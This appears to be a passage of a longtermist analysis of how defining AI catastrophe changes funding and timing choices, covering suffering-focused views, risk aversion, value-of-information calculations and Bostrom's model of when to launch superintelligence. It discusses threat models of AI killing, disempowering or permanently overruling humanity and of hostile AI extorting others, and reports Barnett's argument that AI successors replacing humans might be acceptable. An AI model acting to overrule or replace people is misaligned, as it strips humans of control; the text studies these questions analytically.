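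| Expected catastrophes per century | Cost if all future life is good | Cost under complete ignorance, as published | The same, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 to 0.02 | $0.13 to $0.50 | $32 to $126 | $3,125 to $12,500 |
| 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31 to $1,600 | $7,891 to $394,571 | $781,000 to $39 million |
| 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18 to $50 | $4,509 to $12,626 | $446,000 to $1.25 million |

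As published, the programme loses to the charities on five of the six estimates under complete ignorance. But the published costs in *Axiological Cluelessness* fit the formula only if R is 0.99, the share of the risk that remains, when it should be 0.01, the share removed. With that corrected, the costs are 99 times higher and the programme loses on all six. (The preprint also prints $5.00 where the formula gives $0.50 in the first row.)

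The same slip seems to affect a more reassuring result. Kruus finds that someone 50.1% confident that the future will be good should expect the programme to beat the charities on four of the six estimates. But at 50.1%, almost all the expected good and harm cancel, so each year of life should cost at least 500 times as much as it did originally. The published costs are about three times as high. Kruus spreads the possible futures evenly from wholly good to wholly bad. Under that assumption, the formula requires about 81% confidence. If every future were either wholly good or wholly bad, it would require about 66%. About 50.1% is enough only on the highest of the six estimates of the risk.

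The result also depends on how many people will live. Kruus asks how probable a good future must be for humanity's survival to be worth as much as 10¹⁴ good lives. The required probability is 50.01% if 10¹⁸ people will live and 100% if 10¹⁴ will. If only 30 billion will, no probability is high enough. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that common estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are already too high, partly because they ignore how populations change and the other dangers humanity would still face.

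Complete ignorance about whether the future will be good is hard to defend, because many people try to make it good and very few try to make it bad. Moderate doubt is reasonable, however, and on the corrected figures it is enough to change which work ranks first. Such doubt weakens the case much less for measures against disasters that are likely to happen and that kill people now alive. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* estimates that preventing nuclear war would cost about $1,250 per life saved, without counting future generations. The health charities' cost is about $5,000 per life saved, counting each life as fifty years. The nuclear estimate assumes a 40% chance of such a war within a hundred years and takes its costs from work on biological risks.

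### Alignment and near misses

AI that killed everyone could still settle space itself, so preventing extinction by AI does not have the drawback Gloor sees in preventing pandemics. An AI system with no concern for suffering might create vast numbers of minds as workers or as parts of simulations, and some of them might suffer. It might also fight or threaten other AI systems. An AI system whose goals included compassion would accept some loss of efficiency to avoid these outcomes. Alignment is therefore probably good even from the perspective of people who prioritize reducing suffering.

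Their main worry is a near miss, where developers come close to giving an AI system human values but get something wrong. An attempt to create as many happy minds as possible might produce enormous numbers of miserable ones. People might give the system a definition of suffering that leaves out some kinds of mind, or the people in control might hate another group. A hostile AI system might threaten to cause suffering to extort concessions from a compassionate one. Gloor concludes that, from this perspective, alignment work is roughly neutral or slightly good if researchers pay little attention to such failures, and very good if they take them seriously.

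A clearer definition could change which alignment research someone funds. A funder who most feared suffering would favour systems that people can correct after switching them on, and oppose early attempts to write a complete set of human values into a machine. Gloor expects much of this research to appeal also to people who mainly want a wonderful future, since they too need time to find mistakes. But he thinks the two groups may disagree more if short timelines put researchers under pressure.

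Alignment loses most of its importance if catastrophe is defined as Greaves prefers, as the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. *Beyond Existential Risk* examines a similar rule, maximising the chance that the civilisation humans began will survive in some form. This rule gives no reason to work on alignment, because AI that wiped out humanity would carry the civilisation on. Greaves's definition still gives some reason if the AI might not be sentient. The survival rule would suit someone who thought that the effects of everything short of extinction eventually fade. The paper rejects that view because AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and it judges lock-in this century to be at least as likely as extinction.

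The definition usually changes only the priority of work aimed directly at reducing vast suffering. If 99% of people in some future flourished and 1% lived in agony, almost everyone would welcome a measure that relieved the 1% and left the rest alone. Preventing that whole future would also prevent the agony, but only people with strongly suffering-focused values would call it an improvement. Whether this work is good or bad therefore depends on the method, and Gloor recommends methods that people with other values can support.

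### What a delay would protect

The usual argument for delaying AI has two steps. The first is that an existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all the value of the future, whereas a delay would only postpone that value, so even a small reduction in risk is worth a long wait. The second is that a delay would reduce the risk by giving researchers and governments time to make AI safe.

Barnett argues that the first step works for an asteroid but not for AI. An asteroid could end civilisation, whereas AI systems that killed or overruled humanity might build a civilisation of their own. A utilitarian who counts everyone's welfare equally has no reason to prefer humans as such. Barnett compares the change to one generation replacing another, and concludes that many supporters of delay care about the human species more than their utilitarian argument allows. He accepts that a utilitarian could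 still defend delay by showing that AI systems would not be conscious or would cause great suffering, but he thinks supporters seldom provide evidence for either claim.

Critics replied that we also need evidence that an AI civilisation would be valuable, and that our descendants are more likely than machines to share our values. Barnett answered that people will train AI systems on human data, so the systems' values will not be arbitrary. He thinks we should suspend judgement about which civilisation would be better. But someone who does so can still give some weight to the chance that the machines would feel nothing, since we know that humans are conscious.

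If a flourishing machine civilisation would be an acceptable successor, the main remaining question is how delay would affect people alive today. In an exchange with one critic, Barnett supposed that AI has a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and that a ten-year pause would halve it. About 68 million people a year would die during the pause. If AI could have saved them all, the pause would result in 680 million avoidable deaths, or 8.3% of the world's population, while removing a 1% risk to everyone.

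On these assumptions, a pause benefits living people only if it lowers the risk by more than 8.3 percentage points. But AI would be unlikely to prevent every death from the day it arrived. If it prevented a quarter of them over the decade, the break-even reduction would fall to about two percentage points. A high risk does not by itself favour a pause, since a pause that left a 50% risk unchanged would save nobody. Bostrom has modelled the timing in more detail.

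Delaying AI is more likely than alignment work to switch from helpful to harmful when the aim changes. Delay is good for preventing human extinction or loss of control, provided that people use the time to make AI safer, but it may be harmful if the aim is to preserve intelligent life of any kind or, when the risk is low, to help people alive today.

### Small losses that last

*Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* says that many people concerned with the long-term future have turned their attention from extinction to other dangers, such as extreme concentration of power. The post suggests that faster progress in AI, worries about American government, and social influences may each explain part of the shift.

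*Beyond Existential Risk* illustrates the conflict between the two aims with a strong world government. Suppose terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone, and that a world government would lower the chance of this happening in the present century from 1% to zero. It would also make society permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, which would reduce the value of the future by 5%. The paper divides the effect of any action into two parts:

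overall impact = (P after − P before) × K before + P after × (K after − K before).

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if we avoid it. If K is 100 without the government and 95 with it, and bioweapons are the only threat, then the effect of raising P is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the effect of lowering K is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5, so the government does harm overall. It would be worth creating only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%.

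Opposing this government to prevent a concentration of power would do harm if only extinction mattered, but would do good if all of the future's value counted. Greaves's test for existential catastrophe requires the loss of a large fraction of expected value, such as 90%, and this government destroys only 5%. Changing the definition from extinction to existential catastrophe therefore does not help, and the funder has to count smaller losses as well.

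Maxipok, the rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, would still work if nearly every possible future were either almost worthless or close to the best. Bostrom suggested that sufficiently good civilisations might gradually converge on the best course. *Beyond Existential Risk* objects that a dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it. Different groups might also divide up space and use their shares very differently. The total value could then fall anywhere between the two extremes, and giving better groups a larger share would increase it.

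A more modest defence of maxipok is that most arrangements that would permanently make the future worse would destroy over 90% of its value, and so would be existential catastrophes. If so, preventing concentration of power already counts as reducing existential risk, and people who disagree about maxipok could still fund the same work. A permanent regime might destroy 5% or 95% of the future's value, depending partly on what its rulers would do, and we can't learn that from a definition.

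The paper proposes ways to keep power dispersed, such as ensuring that no single country or company dominates the institutions that govern AI. It also suggests that laws on the rights of digital minds and on space resources should lapse unless legislators renew them. The case for dispersing power is less clear for people who mainly fear suffering. Dispersal makes a single cruel ruler less likely, but Gloor also sees conflict among many AI systems as a possible source of suffering.

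### Attitudes to risk

A funder can keep the same definition and still reverse her choice by changing how she treats risk. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* compared projects to reduce existential risk with charities for people and animals. It modelled a conservative project, which would probably help a little, and a riskier one with a larger expected benefit but a greater chance of doing nothing or making matters worse. It then varied three attitudes:

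- Some people give extra weight to the worst states the world might end up in. For them, both projects remained very strong if the benefits would last 10,000 years or more. If the benefits would last only 100 to 1,000 years, the projects were about as good as campaigns to free hens from cages.
- Some people especially dislike the thought that their own money might achieve nothing or do harm. Even a small amount of this attitude made the riskier project worse than doing nothing.
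- Some people distrust probabilities that rest on little evidence. Strong distrust also made the riskier project worse than doing nothing, but the conservative project could remain good if it was likely to help and unlikely to backfire.

The second attitude has the most striking effect. Someone who cares only about the expected number of lives saved would gamble on saving 1,000 people, rather than save ten for certain, if the gamble had more than a 1% chance of success. Rethink Priorities found that a person who required at least a 3% chance before taking that gamble would not want to fund any of the existential-risk projects it modelled. That person might still agree entirely with other funders about how bad extinction is.

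Fear of the worst outcomes favours preventing extinction in this model partly because the model's bad states combine the suffering of hens, the suffering of shrimp and the loss of humanity's future, but include no future in which humanity survives and people lead terrible lives. If such a future is possible, the same fear can count against preventing extinction. *Longtermism risk and extinction* discusses the resulting tension between philanthropy and attitudes to risk.

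Suppose survival has a 60% chance of leading to a future worth 100 and a 40% chance of leading to one worth −80, while extinction is worth zero. Survival then has an expected value of 28. But one version of risk-weighted expected utility, a theory developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, squares the chance of the better outcome. Someone who followed it would value survival at −80 + 0.36 × 180, or about −15, and would therefore prefer extinction.

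Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* adds that some moral theories do not rank options by expected value. Contractualism, which holds that people must be able to justify their actions to those affected, favours the health projects most certain to help over work on existential risk. Even for someone who maximises expected value, existential-risk work comes out far ahead only under some assumptions, such as that humanity is in an unusually dangerous period that safe and powerful AI would end.

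### Disagreements that moral inquiry cannot settle

Many of these reversals depend on facts as well as values. Two people might agree that losing control matters only if human lives become worse, yet disagree about whether AI systems would treat people well. Philosophy can help them say what a good life is, but to predict how AI systems would behave, they need evidence about how developers train the systems, who controls them, and whether the systems keep their aims as they become more capable.

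Gloor describes two people who both think creating happiness is a tenth as important as preventing suffering. One is optimistic about the future and the other pessimistic, so they might support opposite policies on extinction despite having the same values. Further moral inquiry wouldn't resolve their disagreement unless it changed what they expected to happen.

A funder can sometimes use factual estimates to find out whether she needs to answer the moral question. Suppose a delay to AI would be worth 40 if it protected something she values, and −10 if it only postponed useful technology. If she counts any replacement of humanity as a catastrophe, the delay is worth 40. If she would accept machines that flourished, its value is

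40 − 50q,

where q is the probability that the machines would flourish. At q = 0.5 the delay is worth 15, so she should support it on either view, and a moral answer would be worth nothing to her. At q = 0.9 it is worth −5 if she would accept flourishing machines, so the moral question now matters. The two views recommend different choices only when q is above 0.8.

She may not be able to estimate q well. Whether a machine could be conscious is partly a question in the philosophy of mind, and long-range forecasts of how machines would live are unreliable. But she doesn't need a precise figure if every plausible value is below 0.8.

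### Choices that a clearer definition could change

A clearer definition is most likely to change decisions about delaying AI and giving power to a central authority. People who expect AI successors to flourish need to know whether human survival or control matters in itself before deciding whether to support a delay. A funder choosing between one international project and a system of audits needs to know how bad disempowerment is.

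Someone unsure how much priority suffering deserves might also, after settling that question, move money from general work against extinction to research on the worst ways AI could fail. She would be less likely to abandon alignment altogether, unless she came to care only about whether some intelligent civilisation survives.

While such questions remain open, Rethink Priorities plans to apply several theories of choice and look for options that do well under most of them. Gloor suggests a similar approach to values. He favours AI safety work that guards against the worst failures, along with efforts to improve international cooperation, because people who hope for a wonderful future and people who fear a terrible one can both support them.

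## What waiting costs when powerful AI may come soon

Waiting to settle what counts as a catastrophe can delay a safety measure or advanced AI itself. If a funder holds back a safety grant while she decides, the money may come too late to help. If companies or governments hold back AI, people wait longer for whatever cures and wealth it would bring, but researchers may use the time to make it safer.

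When a funder delays a grant so she can read more, AI development does not slow down. A pause in AI development could give her and everyone else more time to think.

### How long an answer is worth waiting for

The calculations so far assume that the invented funder gets her answer immediately. If she chooses without one, she backs Intervention A, the international project, with an expected value of 55. An 80% reliable answer on whether permanent disempowerment counts as a catastrophe would raise this to 73, because it might lead her to switch to Intervention B, the audits.

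Now suppose the answer takes T months to arrive. The chance that her window is still open halves every M months, and once it closes she can gain nothing from either intervention. Waiting is then worth

73 × 2^(−T/M).

She should wait only if this exceeds 55, which requires T to be less than M × log₂(73/55), or about 0.41M. The table gives the limit on T for answers of different reliability.

| Reliability of the answer | Longest worthwhile wait | If M is 12 months | If M is 36 months |
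|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.68M | 8 months | 24 months |
| 80% | 0.41M | 5 months | 15 months |
| 60% | 0.08M | 4 weeks | 3 months |

If M is 12, she loses about 4 of the 73 she hopes for in the first month of waiting, and five months of waiting would cancel the 18 she would gain from an 80% reliable answer. A 60% reliable answer would add only 3, even without a delay. It might still be worth having if she could get it quickly, such as from a friend over lunch, but she should not delay the grant for a few months to get it.

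Higher stakes do not justify a longer wait for her, because they raise the gain from the answer and the loss from waiting in the same proportion. The relative stakes under the two definitions do matter. If ten times as much is at stake when disempowerment counts, even a certain answer justifies a wait of only 0.27M, or about three months when M is 12. If a tenth as much is at stake, the limit is less than a month.

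She will not know M, so suppose she thinks it equally likely to be 12 or 36. She should then wait no longer than about seven and a half months for an 80% reliable answer, which is less than the average of the two limits, nearly ten months. By the tenth month, the loss she risks if the window is closing quickly outweighs what she would gain if it is closing slowly.

The halving rule applies to an opportunity that might end at any moment, such as a government's willingness to negotiate. Other opportunities end on a known date. If a legislature will vote on an AI bill in nine months and a grant made the day before would be as useful as one made now, the funder loses nothing by waiting until that day. She could spend most of the nine months on even a weak inquiry, but a grant made after the vote would be too late to influence it. Few grants are that flexible, since campaigners need time to hire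 staff and meet legislators, so her real deadline would be earlier.

### Starting work before the answer arrives

The funder can also start the international project and let the inquiry run alongside it. Assume first that the answer arrives while she can still switch, and that the early work on the project is worth nothing if she then abandons it. There is a 38% chance that an 80% reliable inquiry will report that disempowerment counts. The project would then be worth only 5.3 to her and the audits 52.6, so she should switch if that costs less than about 47. Before she starts, she can expect

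73 − 0.38 × (cost of switching),

which is more than the 55 she would get by committing to the project for good, as long as switching costs less than the same 47.

She does not need a guarantee that the answer will come in time, because if she loses the chance to switch first, she still has the project she started while she could. Let P be the chance that she can still switch when the answer arrives. Her expected value is then 55 + P × (18 − 0.38 × cost of switching). The next table compares this with the expected value of waiting when the answer is 80% reliable and the cost of switching is 20.

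| Months until the answer | M | Wait, then choose | Start the project, switch if necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 61.4 | 63.7 |
| 6 | 12 | 51.6 | 62.4 |
| 12 | 12 | 36.5 | 60.2 |
| 3 | 36 | 68.9 | 64.8 |
| 6 | 36 | 65.0 | 64.3 |
| 12 | 36 | 57.9 | 63.3 |

Every figure in the last column is above 55, so committing to the project and ignoring the inquiry is never best here. Waiting is better than starting at once only when the window closes slowly and the answer comes soon, because she then avoids the loss from switching at little risk. When the window closes quickly, waiting a year for the answer loses her a third of what she could have had by acting at once.

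None of this helps if she cannot switch. Governments might have signed a treaty that gives the project sole control of advanced computer chips, or the project might have become powerful enough to resist being dissolved. Officials and companies that once supported audits might no longer support them. An answer would then come too late for her to use, and she would be back to choosing between waiting and committing. This is a serious problem for Intervention A in particular, which is worrying because it puts great power under one authority.

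She could start with the audits. They look worse than the project by 9, but an audit scheme is probably easier to end than a world authority. If the answer arrives in time and she can switch to the project without loss, she can expect 73. Starting with the audits still beats an irreversible commitment to the project if switching loses less than about 29. If the answer takes six months and M is 12, she may be stuck with the audits. Even then, if switching loses nothing, she can expect 65, compared with 55 from the project and 52 from doing nothing until the answer comes. An intervention that looks second-best today can therefore be the right one to start with if it leaves the other available.

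### When AI arrives and when a window closes

People disagree widely about how soon AI will be powerful enough to transform the world. In his early 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes a coming "country of geniuses in a data center". According to Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, Amodei expects AI to reach that level soon after it begins to improve itself, perhaps as early as late 2026 and perhaps a few years later. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers cases where artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas, becomes available immediately or after 5, 10 or 20 years. He also mentions that it could take several decades. He uses these scenarios for calculations and does not give their probabilities.

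A forecast of when AI will arrive is not a forecast of when a funder's window for acting will close, so such a date should not go straight into the waiting formula. If she did use it that way, an even chance of AGI within two years would set M at 24, and she could wait ten months for an 80% reliable answer. If she expected AGI in about twenty years, she would set M at 240 and could wait eight years.

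The chance to start an international project would probably end long before AGI existed. Suppose AGI is five years away, and governments would need three years to negotiate a treaty and another year to build the institution. A funder who wanted to help start the negotiations would have one year to do so. She might have even less time if one country was about to take a clear lead in AI, because that country would then have more to lose by sharing control.

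Other opportunities to act come late. Bostrom expects the most productive safety research to happen between the date when someone could first deploy AGI and the date when someone launches it at scale, when researchers can study the real system. A funder of that research may have her best opportunity after the event that forecasters are trying to predict. Audits could also remain useful for years after launch if companies still obeyed the law.

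The predicted event may not be the one the funder fears. AI could do a scientist's work well before anyone gave it enough power to end human control, or people might carelessly give that power to a weaker system. So she needs to estimate when each intervention would stop making a difference. A general forecast of AI progress helps with that, but she also has to know how long treaties, laws and research take.

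### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom's paper is about the harm of delaying AI itself. He compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks well-designed superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing. He therefore asks which launch date would give people now alive the longest lives. He leaves out future generations, which he says he may address in later work.

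His simplest model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left to live. If the launch succeeds, everyone's risk of death falls permanently to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies an average of about 1,400 more years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching gives people longer lives on average if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

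where x is the probability of failure. This holds for any x below about 97%. The enormous gain in lifespan does most of the work. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, so that people could expect 60, the limit would fall to 33%.

The more useful models let people wait while safety improves. Let p be the probability that a launch today would kill everyone, and let r be the rate at which safety research lowers it. Write m₀ for the yearly risk of death now (1/40) and m₁ for the risk after a successful launch (1/1,400). If people launch after t years, they can expect to live for

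(1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − pe^(−rt)) / m₁

more years. The first part counts the years they live before the launch. The second multiplies their chance of surviving until then by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years they would gain.

Setting the derivative to zero gives a simple rule. People should launch once the probability of failure has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

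If research lowers the danger by 10% a year, that threshold is about 19%. A world that starts at 20% should wait eight months, and one that starts at 50% should wait more than nine years. If research lowers the danger by half every year, the threshold is 3.4%, because each month of waiting lowers the danger so much. If it lowers the danger by only 1% a year, people should launch at 69%, since most of them would die of other causes before the danger fell much further.

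| Yearly fall in the danger | Starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% | Starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |

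The top right figure corrects a misprint in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which gives 14.3 years. A reader who rebuilt the model found that the figure should be about 31 years, and Bostrom's formula gives the same result.

Bostrom then changes the assumptions one at a time. He assumes people care less about years in the distant future, which favours waiting because the promised centuries of life lose much of their value. He makes life after a successful launch twice as good as life today, which favours hurrying. He also assumes people value each extra year of life less the more years they already have, which favours waiting. The table shows the cumulative effect of these changes when research lowers the danger by 10% a year.

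| Assumptions | Wait if the danger starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| People discount future years by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch is also twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| Extra years also matter less to people who have many | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

In these two cases, the changes move the best launch date by a few years at most. They can matter far more when progress is slower. For example, if the danger starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, under the basic model it is best to launch at once, but with the 3% discount the best wait is 29 years.

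### Pausing late

Waiting would reduce the danger more at some stages than at others. Bostrom's next model assumes that safety research goes slowly until AGI exists. Researchers can then study the real system, and for about four months they reduce the danger at a rate of 70% a year. The rate falls to 25% for the next year, is lower still for the five years after that, and finally drops to 2%.

Suppose AGI is five years off and research until then lowers the danger by 5% a year. If launching AGI today would have a 20% chance of killing everyone, the best plan is to pause for nine months once it is available. The best pause is about sixteen months if the chance today is 50%, and only five years even if it is 95%.

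Under Bostrom's model, if people in the same scenario could also speed up the years before AGI, they should reach it as fast as possible whenever the initial danger is 50% or less, and take all of their pause afterwards. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice assumes that a burst of progress will follow the arrival of AGI. Bostrom gives reasons to expect this, but nobody has observed it, and a country or company that had raced to AGI might find it hard to stop for sixteen months while its rivals caught up.

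Bostrom also models what people could learn during the pause. They start out not knowing how dangerous the system is, and they test it each time research has lowered the danger by a fifth. A system with a 30% chance of killing everyone fails a test 30% of the time. The best plan is to launch early if the tests keep going well and to wait if they go badly. This beats choosing a fixed date in advance in all eight of his scenarios, though the gain is never more than 3.6%. Testing makes the average launch two years earlier in one scenario and about two years later in another. The tests help only if the people in charge would let the results change the launch date, a condition Bostrom calls crucial.

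A pause for testing would not settle what counts as a catastrophe unless someone used the time for that as well.

### The definition inside the model

Bostrom's model already defines catastrophe, or failure, as everyone dying or, more generally, as the expected share of people who die. A launch would count as a success even if people then lived for centuries under machines they could never overrule. He adds that people could accept an even higher probability of misaligned superintelligence, possibly 100%, because such a system might not kill everyone.

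People who agree on every forecast can still disagree by years about when to launch superintelligence if only some of them think permanent disempowerment is as bad as death. Suppose there is a 20% chance that superintelligence kills everyone and a further 30% chance that it leaves people alive but permanently powerless, and that research lowers both dangers by 10% a year. In the basic model, someone who counts only deaths should wait eight months. Someone who counts both should start from a 50% risk and wait more than nine years.

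One of Bostrom's readers pointed out that the model also leaves out fates worse than death. The reader argued that if a few powerful people controlled superintelligence, they might keep everyone else in inescapable servitude. For anyone who took such outcomes seriously, including them would lengthen the best time to wait before launching. It could even make never launching the best choice, since a small chance of centuries of misery could outweigh a large chance of centuries of health.

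### How much depends on counting only the living

Bostrom's model leaves out future generations, and this assumption affects the result more than any of his others. In the model, waiting is harmful because people die of old age at a rate of 2.5% a year. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival would not count those deaths as a reason to hurry, since new people replace the old. Their reason to hurry would be that a war, a pandemic or some other disaster might end humanity during the wait.

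The same model can include this. Suppose, for illustration, that other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year and that a successful launch would remove them. The best time to launch is then when the danger from superintelligence has fallen to about 0.9%. If that danger starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the wait is 29 years, compared with eight months when only existing people count. Even if the other dangers were ten times as great, the best wait would be about eight years.

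Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, studied this kind of trade-off earlier. In that model, humanity should launch AGI once the background danger reduces its chances each year by at least as much as another year of work improves them. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, so taking the long view does not mean waiting for perfect safety. Selfish people who valued their own survival should accept even larger risks. Sharing safety techniques could therefore lead to an earlier and more dangerous launch, if the techniques bring the danger down to a level that selfish developers will accept but humanity should not.

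People can want a longer delay without being wholly devoted to future generations. The reader who found Bostrom's misprint also calculated how long people would wait if they were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy to make humanity's future safer. In the case where the danger starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of 8 months. Their life expectancy would drop from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the chance of everyone dying at launch from about 19% to 6%. If they were willing to give up half, they would wait at least 28 years in every case in Bostrom's basic table. The reader calls the method crude, and most people have never considered trading a century of their life for their descendants' safety. Still, the calculation shows that Bostrom's short delays fit only people who give the future almost no weight.

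People now alive also have conflicting interests. Under Bostrom's formula, if the danger falls by 10% a year, a person who can expect only 10 more years should want a launch at any risk below 48%, while someone who can expect 60 more should wait until the risk falls to 13%. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain. He concludes that giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the best date forward. It would instead delay it if a life is complete at about seventy, because the young would then stand to lose something the old have already had. Bostrom rejects that view because he thinks people doubt the value of very long lives mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness.

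### Objections and replies

Häggström finds the paper reckless. His main complaint is that Bostrom chose to publish these calculations and leave the ones that include future generations for later work that may never appear. He is less concerned that the calculations are wrong. He calls the paper's statement of its own limits "a kind of deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom attribute a recommendation to hurry to the model rather than himself.

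Häggström also objects that Bostrom's model replaces what people want with how long and how well they live. He guesses that most people would think it mad to be asked to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. This raises a question that Bostrom leaves out, which is whether anybody has agreed to the risk. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but he thinks it reasonable to require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. On this view, no gain in expected lifespan could justify a launch that most people had refused.

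When readers raised similar criticisms in comments on the online version, Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the narrow perspective as the whole truth about ethics, but that it might be part of a more plausible view and was worth working out separately. He also argued that one can study how a choice would affect people without deciding who should make it. Both replies are fair defences of the research, but they do less to defend the slogan about harbours, which many readers will take as advice.

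Bostrom's readers also disputed how much living people care about future generations. One called the paper's perspective close to sociopathic, and argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. The same reader pointed out that governments plan for nuclear waste centuries ahead. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their current citizens and leave debts to future ones. Another reader thought most people care mainly about those already alive, and cited falling birth rates and the survey in which few people, unprompted, found extinction uniquely bad. Spending patterns are weak evidence either way, since people may neglect the distant future only because they don't know how to help it.

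A further objection is that people might live much longer without superintelligence. One reader complained that Bostrom never estimates the chance that ordinary medical research, or less powerful AI, will slow ageing in the next few decades. He does calculate that if the risk of death fell to its lowest level as soon as AGI became available, the best pause would grow from sixteen months to more than six years, assuming AGI is five years away and the initial danger is 50%. He agreed with readers that progress against ageing would be a good way to make a longer delay worthwhile for people alive today. Funding research on ageing has an extra attraction for someone unsure about the moral question, since everyone would lose less by waiting while they thought it through.

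### Proposals to slow AI down

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes the choice facing a single AI laboratory. A month's delay gives researchers time to protect against future dangers, but existing AI remains dangerous during that month. If the laboratory would otherwise follow the same path a month later, the delay is worthwhile when it removes more future risk than it adds during the wait. For example, suppose the future risk of disaster is 10% and a month of research would cut it by a thirtieth, or about 0.33 percentage points. The delay is worthwhile if existing systems have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster that month, but not if they have a 0.5% chance.

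The assumption that the laboratory resumes the same path is weak, because the laboratory may have more computing power when it restarts and could then advance faster than it would have without the pause. Bostrom fears the same thing on a larger scale, that AI might leap ahead after a pause if chips and algorithms kept improving during it.

The ways of slowing AI that Bostrom discusses in 2026 would gain very different amounts of time.

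| Proposal | Time gained | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company stops to make its system safer | At most a few months, until a rival catches up | The lead may be too small to use |
| The United States and China suspend large training runs | A fixed period that they agree in advance | Each has to check that the other's data centres are idle |
| A government imposes a moratorium | Longer, with no natural end | An exemption for national security could move AI into military hands |
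| Countries agree to prohibit advanced AI | Unlimited | Enforcement could lead to a worldwide system of control, or the ban could become permanent |

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for the last of these in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want a global ban on advanced AI, on the computing infrastructure that supports it and on research into better algorithms. Their treaty would have no end date, although Bostrom reads them as wanting humanity to build superintelligence after a very long delay. Bostrom prefers the first option where possible, because it needs no new authority and ends by itself. He also warns that pausing too early could make people less willing to pause again when it would do more good.

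A pause could give more time for moral inquiry, but only if it kept the window for action open. Suppose the hypothetical funder's window stayed fully open during a six-month pause and then began to close as before, with M at 12. She could then wait 11 months instead of 5 for an 80% reliable answer. But if governments lost interest in an international project during the pause because the danger seemed to have passed, she might have less time than before.

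Someone who mainly fears extinction might accept a worldwide authority strong enough to enforce a ban. Someone more worried about losing self-government may think the only delay worth having is a few months taken out of a company's lead. So a funder may need at least a rough view of the moral question before deciding whether to pay for more time to study it.

This kind of delay can also be hard to end. Bostrom compares a society that keeps postponing a launch to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. If healthy, middle-aged people always hold power, each new group of leaders may prefer to wait a few more decades. An inquiry into what counts as a catastrophe could keep being extended in the same way, since there will always be another argument to read. The funder can guard against this by setting a deadline while she can still estimate what the wait is worth, then backing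 whichever intervention looks best when the deadline arrives.
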